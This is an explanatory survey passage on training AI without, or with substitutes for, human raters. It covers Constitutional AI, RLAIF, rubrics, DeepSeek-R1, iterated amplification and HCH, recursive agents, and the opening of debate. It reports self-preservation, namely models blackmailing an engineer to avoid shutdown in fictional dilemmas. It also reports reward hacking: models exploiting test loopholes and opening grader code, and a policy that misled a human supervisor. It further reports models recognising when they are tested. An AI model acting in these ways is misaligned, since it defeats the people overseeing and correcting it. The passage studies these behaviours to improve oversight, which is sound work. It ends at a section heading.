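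Even a real internal representation may have little effect on a model's behavior. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of being tested has so far had only modest effects on what the model does.

The most direct evidence that a model both represents its grader and uses that representation comes from Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found that unstated reasoning about graders increased over training, and that steering the network away from its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. Steering can also lower reward by damaging the network, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret without a comparison to equally strong steering in random directions.

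### Removing or replacing the rater

Removing human raters does not undo what pretraining taught a language model about people. Pretraining text describes exams, examiners and people who tell others what they want to hear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that the distinction between test prompts and ordinary ones was already present in the base version of Olmo 3, an open model, before any training on preferences.

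Designers can still remove the reward for using that knowledge to win approval. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. These models were correct more often, and their errors misled people far less often. This works only where somebody knows the right answers, and nobody does in the stolen diamond example.

In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the rater, but a policy can learn to predict a program's verdicts just as it can learn to predict a person's. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four open models before and after reinforcement learning that relied largely on such checks. The models' average rate of exploiting loopholes was higher after training on all but one of the evaluations. Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 versions they studied searched for or opened the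 grader's code in up to a third of runs on tests designed to provoke this.

Replacing the rater therefore changes who or what the policy has a reason to model. Using a program can be worthwhile, because it has no opinions to flatter, and learning where its tests are stored doesn't teach a policy which arguments persuade people. It doesn't fully protect people, though. In the experiment with the broken promise, the grader was a program, but a human supervisor was still misled. The harm from modeling a grader depends on how far its verdicts depart from what the designers want.

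## AI raters and written principles in place of human raters

Designers can replace human raters with a language model that reads two answers and picks one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Designers can still fit a reward model to the rater's choices and train a policy against it. The AI rater is cheap and fast, and designers can change its instructions by editing a sentence. But its standards for good answers come from text that people wrote, so the procedure still contains a model of human judgment.

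### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot at Anthropic to be harmless without asking people which of its answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles for each of two stages of training and called them a constitution.

The first stage starts with a chatbot that ordinary RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it will assist with almost anything. The researchers give it a request designed to provoke a harmful answer. For example, they ask for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and it recommends an app. They then tell it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. When they tell it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against hacking. The chatbot critiques and revises its answer four times per request, each time with a principle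 drawn at random. Finally, the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers and on the helpful chatbot's answers to ordinary requests, which is behavioral cloning with an AI system as the demonstrator.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they revised their responses without critiquing them first. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and by the third revision the chatbot advises against theft and suggests food banks. The next critique is that discussing the law may be too intense for young children, so the model removes that discussion, although nothing in the request suggested that the user was a child.

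In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each provocative request, and a separate language model compares them. This rater reads the conversation, a randomly chosen principle and the two answers, marked A and B. The researchers take the probabilities it assigns to A and B as the next token and rescale them to sum to 1. If A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.2, the label is 75% for A. These graded labels worked much better than recording only the winner.

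In another version, the rater reasons in writing before it chooses. Its reasoning usually settles on one answer, so its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them learned to give extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore kept the labels between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 99% corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and a label of 60% to a gap of 0.4.

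The training still used a good deal of human feedback. The reward model trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of the total. People also wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests, and a language model generated the rest from examples. The chatbot that wrote the critiques and revisions had already been trained on human comparisons, and the researchers wrote sample critiques and verdicts for the models to follow.

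Human evaluators found the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm, and it hardly ever evaded a question. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the rater. The older human comparisons came from workers who often rewarded evasive answers, while the evaluators in the new tests were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections if both were equally harmless. Human raters given the new instructions might also have produced a less evasive chatbot.

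### What it takes to apply a principle

Under one principle for comparing answers, the rater must choose the less harmful one, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Suppose the request is again for a way into the neighbor's wifi. Answer A is a flat refusal. Answer B explains that the network is private and suggests asking the neighbor for the password.

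To choose between a flat refusal and the suggestion, the rater needs some idea of what the user will do next. The user may look for instructions elsewhere if refused, or may follow the suggestion if given it. The rater also has to know that people generally object to strangers using their network, and when an explanation starts to sound like a lecture. The principle doesn't include this information. Its second half is explicitly a human model, since it makes the rater predict what an imaginary person would say. Another principle refers to Martin Luther King Jr. and Gandhi, and another to what is least likely to offend a socially aware audience.

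The rater's knowledge of such people comes mostly from its pretraining. In the version without written reasoning, the rater is a pretrained language model that has had no RLHF. It gives its verdict by predicting which letter would come next in a document that contains the principle, the answers and the researchers' sample verdicts. It is much harder to say whose approval this rater predicts than it is for InstructGPT's reward model, which predicted the approval of about 40 contractors.

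The wording of the principles may also matter less than their prominence suggests. When Bai and colleagues used more principles for revisions, the revised answers became more varied but did not score better for harmlessness. One explanation is that the model had already learned a general concept of harm, and almost any of the principles would prompt it to apply that concept.

Changing the wording of the principles can still correct particular faults. Policies that had trained for too long became preachy and added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative requests. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. With human raters, the same correction would have required new instructions and a new round of comparisons. Bai and colleagues also point out that people can read a short list of principles but can't work out the combined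 effect of tens of thousands of comparisons. This is an advantage, but readers still can't tell from the principles how the rater will interpret a word like "harmful".

### How closely AI raters match people

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a cleaner experiment. They trained policies with the same procedure on the same kinds of data and changed only whether people or Google's PaLM 2 L labeled the comparisons. Human evaluators then judged the results. The baseline in the table is the model before reinforcement learning.

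| Task | AI labels that matched people's | Policy trained on human labels | Policy trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78% | Preferred to baseline 73% of the time | Preferred to baseline 71% of the time |
| Helpful dialogue | 69% | Preferred to baseline 64% of the time | Preferred to baseline 63% of the time |
| Harmless dialogue | 72% | 76% of answers harmless | 88% of answers harmless |

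In direct comparisons on the first two tasks, evaluators did not significantly prefer either policy. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training on both kinds of label was no better than training on human labels alone.

The 78% agreement is slightly above the 73% to 77% rate at which people agree with each other about such summaries, but Lee and colleagues measured it only on comparisons where the human rater had been very confident, which are presumably easier. Agreement with people may also understate the quality of AI labels. In the harmlessness experiment, the AI labels differed from people's in more than a quarter of cases yet produced the more harmless policy, so some of the disagreements may have been mistakes by the people.

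Agreement with people is also an incomplete measure of an AI rater because it ignores the pattern of the errors. Imagine two AI raters that each match people on 80% of comparisons. The first errs at random. The second always picks the longer answer, which is the worse one in 20% of comparisons. With enough data, a reward model fitted to the first rater's verdicts will still rank the better answers higher. One fitted to the second rater's verdicts can learn that longer is better, and a policy trained on it will write longer and longer answers. This risk is greater when one model supplies every label, because its biases affect all of them, whereas many human raters are likely to have somewhat different biases.

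The difference between random and systematic error may explain another of Lee and colleagues' results. The smallest version of PaLM 2 matched people's verdicts on summaries only 63% of the time, but evaluators preferred the policy trained on its labels to the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the large version. One would expect this if the small version's errors were mostly random, since a rater who is right 63% of the time still favors the better summary on average. More accurate labels did produce a significantly better policy in a separate experiment, though it compared only two policies.

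Designers can remove some biases if they know about them. Language models tend to favor an answer because of its position, so Lee and colleagues had the rater judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. A rater that always picked the first answer would then give each answer 50%, which teaches the reward model nothing but does no harm. A bias towards confident or flattering answers is harder to correct, because swapping the order doesn't remove it.

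Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. A language model rated each of the policy's answers from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each. This avoids using a reward model on answers unlike those it was trained on. For helpful dialogue, the rater was a copy of the policy before training, and evaluators preferred the trained policy to the original 66% of the time. A model can apparently improve by learning from its own judgments, which fits Swamy and colleagues' suggestion that judging an answer is often easier than writing it.

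### Rubrics

A constitution applies the same general principles to every request, whereas a rubric contains criteria for one particular request. Rubrics have become a common form of AI feedback. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes a rubric of weighted criteria in four categories: essential facts or safety checks, important reasoning, optional matters of style, and common pitfalls.

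Suppose a patient with a stomach ulcer asks whether she can take ibuprofen. A rubric might give 5 points for warning her against it, 3 for suggesting that she ask a pharmacist about alternatives and 1 for being brief. If the reward is the share of points earned, an answer that meets only the first criterion gets 56%. A brief answer that suggests asking a pharmacist but omits the warning gets 44%. Under the instructions for writing rubrics, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but adding up points doesn't enforce this. The designers would need to give the warning a much larger weight or reject any answer without it.

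Rubrics make the grader's job easier, because checking whether an answer warns against ibuprofen requires less knowledge of people than deciding which of two answers would serve the patient better. Writing the rubric requires that knowledge instead, since the model that writes it has to predict which omissions would matter to the patient. That model also uses the reference answer, so the judgment of whoever wrote that answer affects the reward too.

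Designers use rubrics even for questions with a known right answer, because checking the answer doesn't show how the system reached it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize faulty steps in mathematical solutions that reach the right answer. It also cites work in which combining automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones produced better results than either method alone.

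### Training on reasons

Principles can also shape the examples a model learns from, without a rater comparing its answers. Anthropic had found that, in fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this.

Examples of good behavior worked better when they included the reasons for it. According to the summary *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on answers that contained ethical deliberation cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 22% to 3%. The same answers without the deliberation cut it only to 15%. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advises a user facing a dilemma helped as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and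 colleagues found that training on such scenarios improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

Anthropic's announcement, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did up to 96% of the time. Newer models may do better partly because they recognize that the test is fictional, but that would not easily explain why adding reasons to the same answers made such a difference.

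With this approach, the policy learns from the examples without being rewarded for pleasing a rater. People exercise judgment when they choose the dilemmas and decide which reasons count as good. The model then has to apply those reasons to situations the examples don't cover, using what it has already learned about people.

### Choosing between research proposals

AI raters struggle more when experts find it hard to agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

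The estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions and 68% for verdicts they gave afterward with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. Random guessing on 92 pairs would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of several models, so it may not have been better than chance. It agreed with 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal addressed it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on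 general tests of AI agents.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance, since the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. A more basic problem is that nobody carried out the proposals, so when a model disagrees with the researchers, the test can't show which of them is right.

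*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this difficulty by scoring results. Models and human experts each designed a series of experiments to solve a fixed research problem, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. They were scored on how much computing their experiments needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals, so the two tests don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that poor agreement with experts is weak evidence of poor research ability. Agreement is still the relevant measure for an AI rater meant to replace those experts.

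### Automatic checks in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced raters with automatic checks of mathematics and code on a large scale. The company first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. One part of the reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known answer or the program passed its tests. The other part depended on whether the model put its reasoning and answer in the required format.

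For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Leaving format aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. This calculation doesn't involve predicting what a person would approve of.

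R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American high school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek chose not to use reward models for reasoning because it had found that policies learn to exploit them in long training runs.

People still contributed to R1-Zero in other ways. Its starting model had learned from web pages and e-books, so it already had a model of how people write and solve problems. Some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, which were probably trained with human feedback. Human knowledge also went into the checks. DeepSeek selected the tests using correct and incorrect programs submitted to programming contests, and it left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to verify.

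R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a more useful chatbot, called R1, DeepSeek went back to the same pretrained model and added several training stages.

| Stage of R1's training | What the model learned from | Where a human model came in |
|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning | Thousands of worked solutions, mostly adapted from R1-Zero's | Annotators rewrote some in a more natural, conversational style, and an AI model imitated them |
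| First reinforcement learning | Automatic checks, plus a reward for staying in one language | The language reward assumes that readers prefer one language |
| Second fine-tuning | About 800,000 examples, including the model's own best answers | The examples included writing and other general tasks |
| Second reinforcement learning | Automatic checks, joined by reward models for the last 400 of 1,700 steps | The reward models predicted helpfulness and safety |

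The figure of 800,000 comes from *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated. In the first round of reinforcement learning, only the language reward relied on an assumption about what people like. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly lowered performance but kept it because people find the result more readable. The annotators' conversational style was also meant for users, who tend to find first-person reasoning more engaging. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

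DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons made by another of its models, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favor long ones. It used the reward models only for the last 400 steps because the policy might have learned to exploit them over a longer period.

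The last round of reinforcement learning raised R1's score on the mathematics competition only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Its score on ArenaHard, a test in which an AI judge compares chatbots' answers, rose from 75.6% to 92.3%. But DeepSeek-V3 had made the training comparisons using judging instructions in ArenaHard's format. So some of the improvement may come from learning what an AI judge with those instructions prefers, and the score doesn't measure how much of the improvement users would notice.

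## Iterated amplification and HCH: building on a model of a person's deliberation

Raters can reward a good answer only if they can recognize one. For some questions, such as which of two transit networks would serve a city better, nobody can do this reliably, and waiting to see how the networks turn out would take years. Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on such questions. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and a new model learns from the answer the person puts together from theirs. The designers have to model how a person thinks through a question, as well as what she would approve of.

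### A person and her copies

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates amplification with an example of how someone might compare two transit designs. She asks copies of the model which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong, then weighs their answers. The person and the copies can work together inefficiently, as long as they do better than one copy would alone.

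The next step is distillation, in which a new model learns to give the team's final answer directly, without asking any subquestions. This is behavioral cloning with the whole team as the demonstrator. The new model then becomes the person's assistant, and the cycle repeats. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes it as

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n])),

where H is the person and A[n] is the model after n rounds. Suppose that A[0] is useless, the person always asks three subquestions, and distillation is perfect. A[1] then answers as well as the person does alone, A[2] as well as a team of 4, A[3] as well as a team of 13, and A[4] as well as a team of 40.

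*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification and describes an addition in which the amplified system inspects the model during training. Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many applications the model would instead be trained to maximize a reward function learned from the team's answers. That would bring back the danger of over-optimizing a reward model.

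### HCH, the ideal behind the method

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is what the team would become if the rounds went on forever and every imitation were perfect. Paul Christiano defines it in *Humans Consulting HCH* as a person who can consult a machine that answers exactly as she would if she could consult the machine. In effect, she consults copies of herself, who consult further copies, and so on. He considers this the best precise model so far of "a human's enlightened judgment", but also pretty problematic.

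Iterated amplification therefore involves two models of a person. One is a learned model of the small steps she takes, meaning the subquestions she asks and the conclusions she draws from the answers. Designers can check its predictions against a record of what she did. The other is HCH, an explicit model of what she would conclude if she could deliberate for far longer than anyone can, so there is no record to check it against. Designers who aim for HCH assume that she would accept its answer on reflection.

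Christiano and colleagues present their method as an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning. For such hard questions, inverse reinforcement learning would need a model of human thinking accurate enough to predict what people would want if they didn't have their limitations. Amplification doesn't require designers to write down that model, but they still have to assume that many ordinary steps, combined, will be equivalent to it.

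The definition of HCH is also circular. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a reader points out that many different machines may satisfy it, some of them weird. If the person passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its reply, a machine that always answers "yes" fits the definition, and so does one that always answers "no". A tree with a bottom level avoids this problem because the people there have nobody to ask.

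A finite tree can still go wrong through ordinary mistakes. A tree with three subquestions per question and three levels below the top has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 people. If each person errs independently 2% of the time, and any error spoils the result, the tree is right about 45% of the time (0.98 to the power of 40).

If three people answer each question independently and the majority decides, the figure rises to 95%. But copies of one person, or of one model, tend to make the same mistakes. If all three voters share half of their mistakes, voting raises the figure only to about 66%.

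*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how well voting can correct errors that are mostly independent. Language models solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, without a single mistake. Even with an error rate of one in a million per move, the chance of doing this would have been only 35%. For each move, the system sampled answers until one had enough votes, and a few moves needed many more rounds of voting than the rest. The puzzle has a known solution that divides neatly into moves, so the result is evidence that voting can remove slips, but it doesn't show that a system can find the right way to divide a question.

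### Five puzzles and a scripted person

Christiano and colleagues tested the training process on five kinds of puzzle. One is equivalent to seeing how a shuffle rearranges 64 cards and working out where a card will be after up to 63 repeats. To find the card's position after 40 repeats, one can find its position after 20, then ask where a card in that position will be after another 20. The others involve following chains of definitions, adding up the values that match a pattern, and finding labels and shortest paths in networks.

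A hand-written program took the person's place and split the questions by fixed rules. The researchers trained a second network, the predictor, to imitate the program's choices and used it to generate the model's training data. A real person would save a great deal of time this way, because she would only have to provide enough examples for the predictor to learn how she splits questions and combines answers. She couldn't provide them all at the start, though, because the answers she receives change as the model improves.

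At first, the model answered at random. The amplified system could handle two or three shuffles without the model's help, because the program received correct answers to questions about a single shuffle. Once the model had learned these cases, the system could use its answers to handle more shuffles, and so on up to 63. The model was always somewhat less accurate than the system it was imitating.

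The method solved all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the program, depending on the puzzle, while training on correct answers needed tens of millions of them. The finished model did not have to follow the program's procedure, and could learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

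So the recursion can be stable even though the model's training targets keep changing. But no person took part in the experiments. The predictor, which would normally be the learned human model, only had to learn a program's fixed rules. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can break interesting real questions into parts.

### Summarizing novels

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a related method with real people. A program cut each novel into passages. GPT-3 summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, until one summary remained. Wu and colleagues trained the same model to summarize at every level, first by behavioral cloning and then by RLHF.

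A rater comparing two summaries had to read only the text that the model had just summarized, which at the upper levels was a set of earlier summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgment would have cost over 50 times as much if raters had read the whole book. But a rater who hasn't read the book can't penalize a summary for omitting a clue that an earlier summary had already left out. Her approval, and therefore the reward model's prediction of it, applies to a single summarization step, not to how well the final summary reflects the book.

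For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events. Ratings for whole books were also lower than for any of the separate steps, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

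Some errors came from splitting the text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the model mistook this request for a dance for a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes his meaning clear, but the model was given only the one passage. Wu and colleagues also doubt that the method could detect a slow build-up of love or resentment, since each sign may be too minor to appear in a chapter summary.

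This was only part of iterated amplification. The researchers used a fixed way of splitting and left out the distillation step, which would have produced a model that summarizes a book in one go. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still lists iterated amplification among the methods that nobody has evaluated on realistic tasks.

### Whether short deliberations add up to long ones

The research organization Ought studied factored cognition, its term for splitting thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate to 100 copies of yourself. If each copy has another 100 copies, the team does about 2,500 hours of work, more than a year of full-time work for one person. But someone who spends a year on a physics problem can first learn the physics, while no one on the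 team has more than 15 minutes to learn anything.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes an experiment in which programmers took turns on mathematical programming problems, each spending ten minutes before handing the notes and code to someone new. A person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of work. On one problem, a mistake in a single line of code remained until the end of a chain of 41 people, none of whom had much time to look for it.

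One participant recalled making the most progress when the handover notes contained a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. At other times, reading the notes took all ten minutes.

Goldhaber and Evans draw only a weak conclusion, that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, so many attempts barely started. A relay also differs from HCH, in which a person who delegates a question gets the answer back and can ask another.

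Ought (2020) tested trees more directly. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Other participants judged individual steps without seeing the rest of the tree, and a claim passed only if every step did. On 49 trees, about half for false claims, this procedure gave the right verdict 69% of the time. But Ought chose the rule for combining the participants' estimates after seeing the results, and other rules gave between 55% and 67%.

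The participants disagreed widely, and some missing context was hard to supply. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the activists "kids" and "brats", words Ebert used in his review to mean immature adults. The evidence of their age was spread across the review, so no one could rebut the claim with a short quotation.

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the relay's failure was predictable, because companies already show how badly people split up intellectual work. A lawyer who doesn't know the business and an owner who doesn't know the law will usually write a worse contract than an owner who knows both. Wentworth also worried about which messages would survive in a huge tree. If someone near the bottom writes a persuasive but mistaken warning, each person above may pass it on, so the answers that reach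 the top may be the most persuasive ones and not the most accurate. This could happen even if everyone meant well. (Wentworth described the essay as a deliberately uncharitable statement of intuitions.)

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted that the relay would go badly with ten-minute turns, but he saw differences between companies and HCH. The copies share aims, so there should be less office politics. Designers can also work out one good way of cooperating and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. And a tree can become far larger than any company. With two subquestions per question, 100 rounds correspond to about 2¹⁰⁰ people.

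The second of these differences seems to matter most for methodical work like splitting questions. Wentworth accepted it and said researchers should test it on people now. Size is a weaker argument, since Wentworth observed that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shared aims help with politics but not with the novel or the film review, where people lacked information that someone else had.

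The disagreement is about how many important questions can be split cleanly into smaller ones. Production lines show that some tasks can be split this way, but a method for aligning AI in general would have to split nearly all of its questions cleanly. Christiano acknowledges in *Prize for probable problems* that the approach might fail if amplification can't handle some parts of cognition.

### Whether the imitation stays faithful

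Even a tree that answers well might not preserve the person's aims. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared such a tree to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The whole system can hold a conversation in Chinese, but the person inside can't use it to order the meal he wants. In the same way, a tree of people who each learn only a little algebra might carry out advanced mathematics that none of them understands. Their good intentions then couldn't affect what the mathematics is used for.

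Christiano replied that his argument doesn't depend on good parts making a good whole. He expects a system to go wrong because something in it searches for answers that meet a harmful standard, such as getting approval. His plan is to start with weak models that don't do this, combine them in ways that don't introduce it, and repeat. He agreed that the method fails if the people in the tree set up such a search themselves. He thinks whether they can become more capable without one again depends on how far thinking can be split up.

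Yudkowsky's other main objection was that an exact copy of a person is harder to build than a system that outperforms her. For example, playing Go exactly as a particular master did is harder than beating him. He also argued that a system able to imitate people that well would already be dangerous, so designers would have to trust it before they could use it. He still found the basic idea exciting, because a perfect copy of a person would have her aims and no others, unlike a system trained to maximize her approval.

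Whether an inexact copy is safe depends on how it differs from the person. A copy that behaves exactly like her but is slightly less clever would probably be fine. But if the only guarantee is that people can't tell the copy apart from her, it could still do harm that they can't detect. For example, it might write a program that solves a Rubik's cube but also uses the computer's memory to send out radio signals.

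Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He proposed having the amplified system, which is smarter than each new model, oversee that model with some access to its internal workings, and searching for situations in which the model would behave badly. He considered both hard unsolved problems and said he would largely give up on the approach if either proved impossible.

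Under this reply, the human model no longer has to be accurate enough to guarantee safety. Its errors may make the system less capable, as long as they don't make it harmful. Oversight has to provide that guarantee instead. The book experiment illustrates why this is difficult, since a rater who sees only summaries can't tell what the summaries left out.

### AI agents that split up their own tasks

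By 2026, language models were routinely splitting tasks and delegating the parts to copies of themselves. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), the instructions let the parent agent decide how to divide a task and how many subagents to start. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that people can't split tasks fast or well enough for iterated amplification to scale, and cites evidence that reasoning models can learn to do this.

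Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train one model to do both the delegating and the delegated work. Each agent receives

reward = own success + λ × average success of its subagents,

where success is a number from 0 to 1. On a crafting game, the researchers trained the model only on tasks of medium difficulty, and it went on to solve much harder ones by delegating up to ten levels deep. When subtasks could run in parallel, agents across the experiments finished up to 2.5 times faster than agents working alone.

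The reward uses the average success of the subagents so that an agent gains nothing just by starting more of them. But it can still reward useless delegation. At λ = 0.4, an agent that fails its own task but hands out trivial subtasks, all of which succeed, receives 0.4. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) notes that success on subtasks doesn't show that they were the right subtasks. Its remedy is to also train the model to write rubrics for the work. A rubric's score can't simply be success on the task, because the same network writes the rubrics and does the work, and could learn to inflate its scores without improving.

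Some agents also avoid the loss of context that hampered the relay and the summaries. In *ReCAP* (2025), an agent working on a subtask keeps the plan and history of the larger task, and revises the plan after each step. This makes splitting up a task more practical, but the subtasks lose the independence that factored cognition was meant to give them. If every subtask needs most of the context, none is small enough for a person to check quickly.

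### The recursion without a person

These agents show that a system can split tasks without human help, but they rely on an outside measure of success. In the crafting game, an automatic check determines whether the agent has succeeded. For questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, Gandhi and colleagues scored the final answers against known ones and used another language model to judge the subtasks. Christiano and colleagues meant iterated amplification to work without an outside measure, so the standard for a good answer had to come from whoever split the questions.

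| Who splits the questions | What determines a good answer |
|---|---|
| A person | Her choice of subquestions and how she weighs the answers |
| A script | The rules its programmers wrote |
| A language model imitating a person | Its picture of how she would think, including its errors |
| An agent with an outside reward | The reward |
| Copies of the model, with no person and no reward | Whatever the copies already tend to answer |

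A script works for card shuffles because the rules of the task fully define the right answer. No such rules define the right transit network, so someone has to decide how to weigh shorter commutes against cheaper tickets and which risks are acceptable. A language model can make these decisions, but like an AI rater, it relies on its own model of human judgment, which is harder to trace to particular people.

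If the designers remove the person without replacing her, the formula becomes A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(A[n])), and each model learns from a group of copies of the last. If the first model answers at random, the next has nothing useful to learn from. A model that starts with some ability might improve for a while, since several attempts can be better than one, but the process includes no check on whether it has improved. Yudkowsky gave the example of a Go-playing network that plays slightly better if it runs for longer. Designers could train a second network to predict the first one's later conclusions directly, run the second network for longer, and repeat. Without a rule for who wins, the result would be whatever way of evaluating Go positions the process happened to produce.

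AlphaGo Zero avoided this because it had the rules of Go. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes AlphaGo Zero's training as the same cycle of amplification and distillation. A search through possible moves improved on the network's first choice, and the network then learned to make the better choice without the search. The article suggests that language models could improve greatly in the same way. Where no such rules exist, the method depends on Christiano's expectation that people would reach good enough answers if given enough time to think.

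## Debate: training systems to convince a human judge

In debate, two AI systems with opposing interests argue over a question in front of a judge, and training reinforces the arguments that win. The systems have to find the right subquestions, a task that iterated amplification leaves to a person or a model of that person. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions whose answers people can't evaluate unaided. They arrived at it while trying to understand amplification better.

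### The rules of the game

The two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Alice and Bob can be two copies of one network that trains by playing against itself. After training, the designers can ask the network for an answer without holding a debate.

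Suppose a traveler asks where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the traveler's mind. If both debaters play well, they follow the one line of argument that decides the matter instead of listing every beach and flight, and the traveler only has to judge the point where it ends.

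Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose that a lie wins unless the opponent refutes it to the judge's satisfaction, and that an honest debater wins half the time. If opponents refute 70% of lies, a liar wins only 30% of the time, so training favors honesty. If they refute only 40%, a liar wins 60% of the time, so training favors lying. These percentages depend on the judge as well as the debaters, because a refutation fails if the judge can't follow it or doesn't believe it.

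### What a perfect judge could settle

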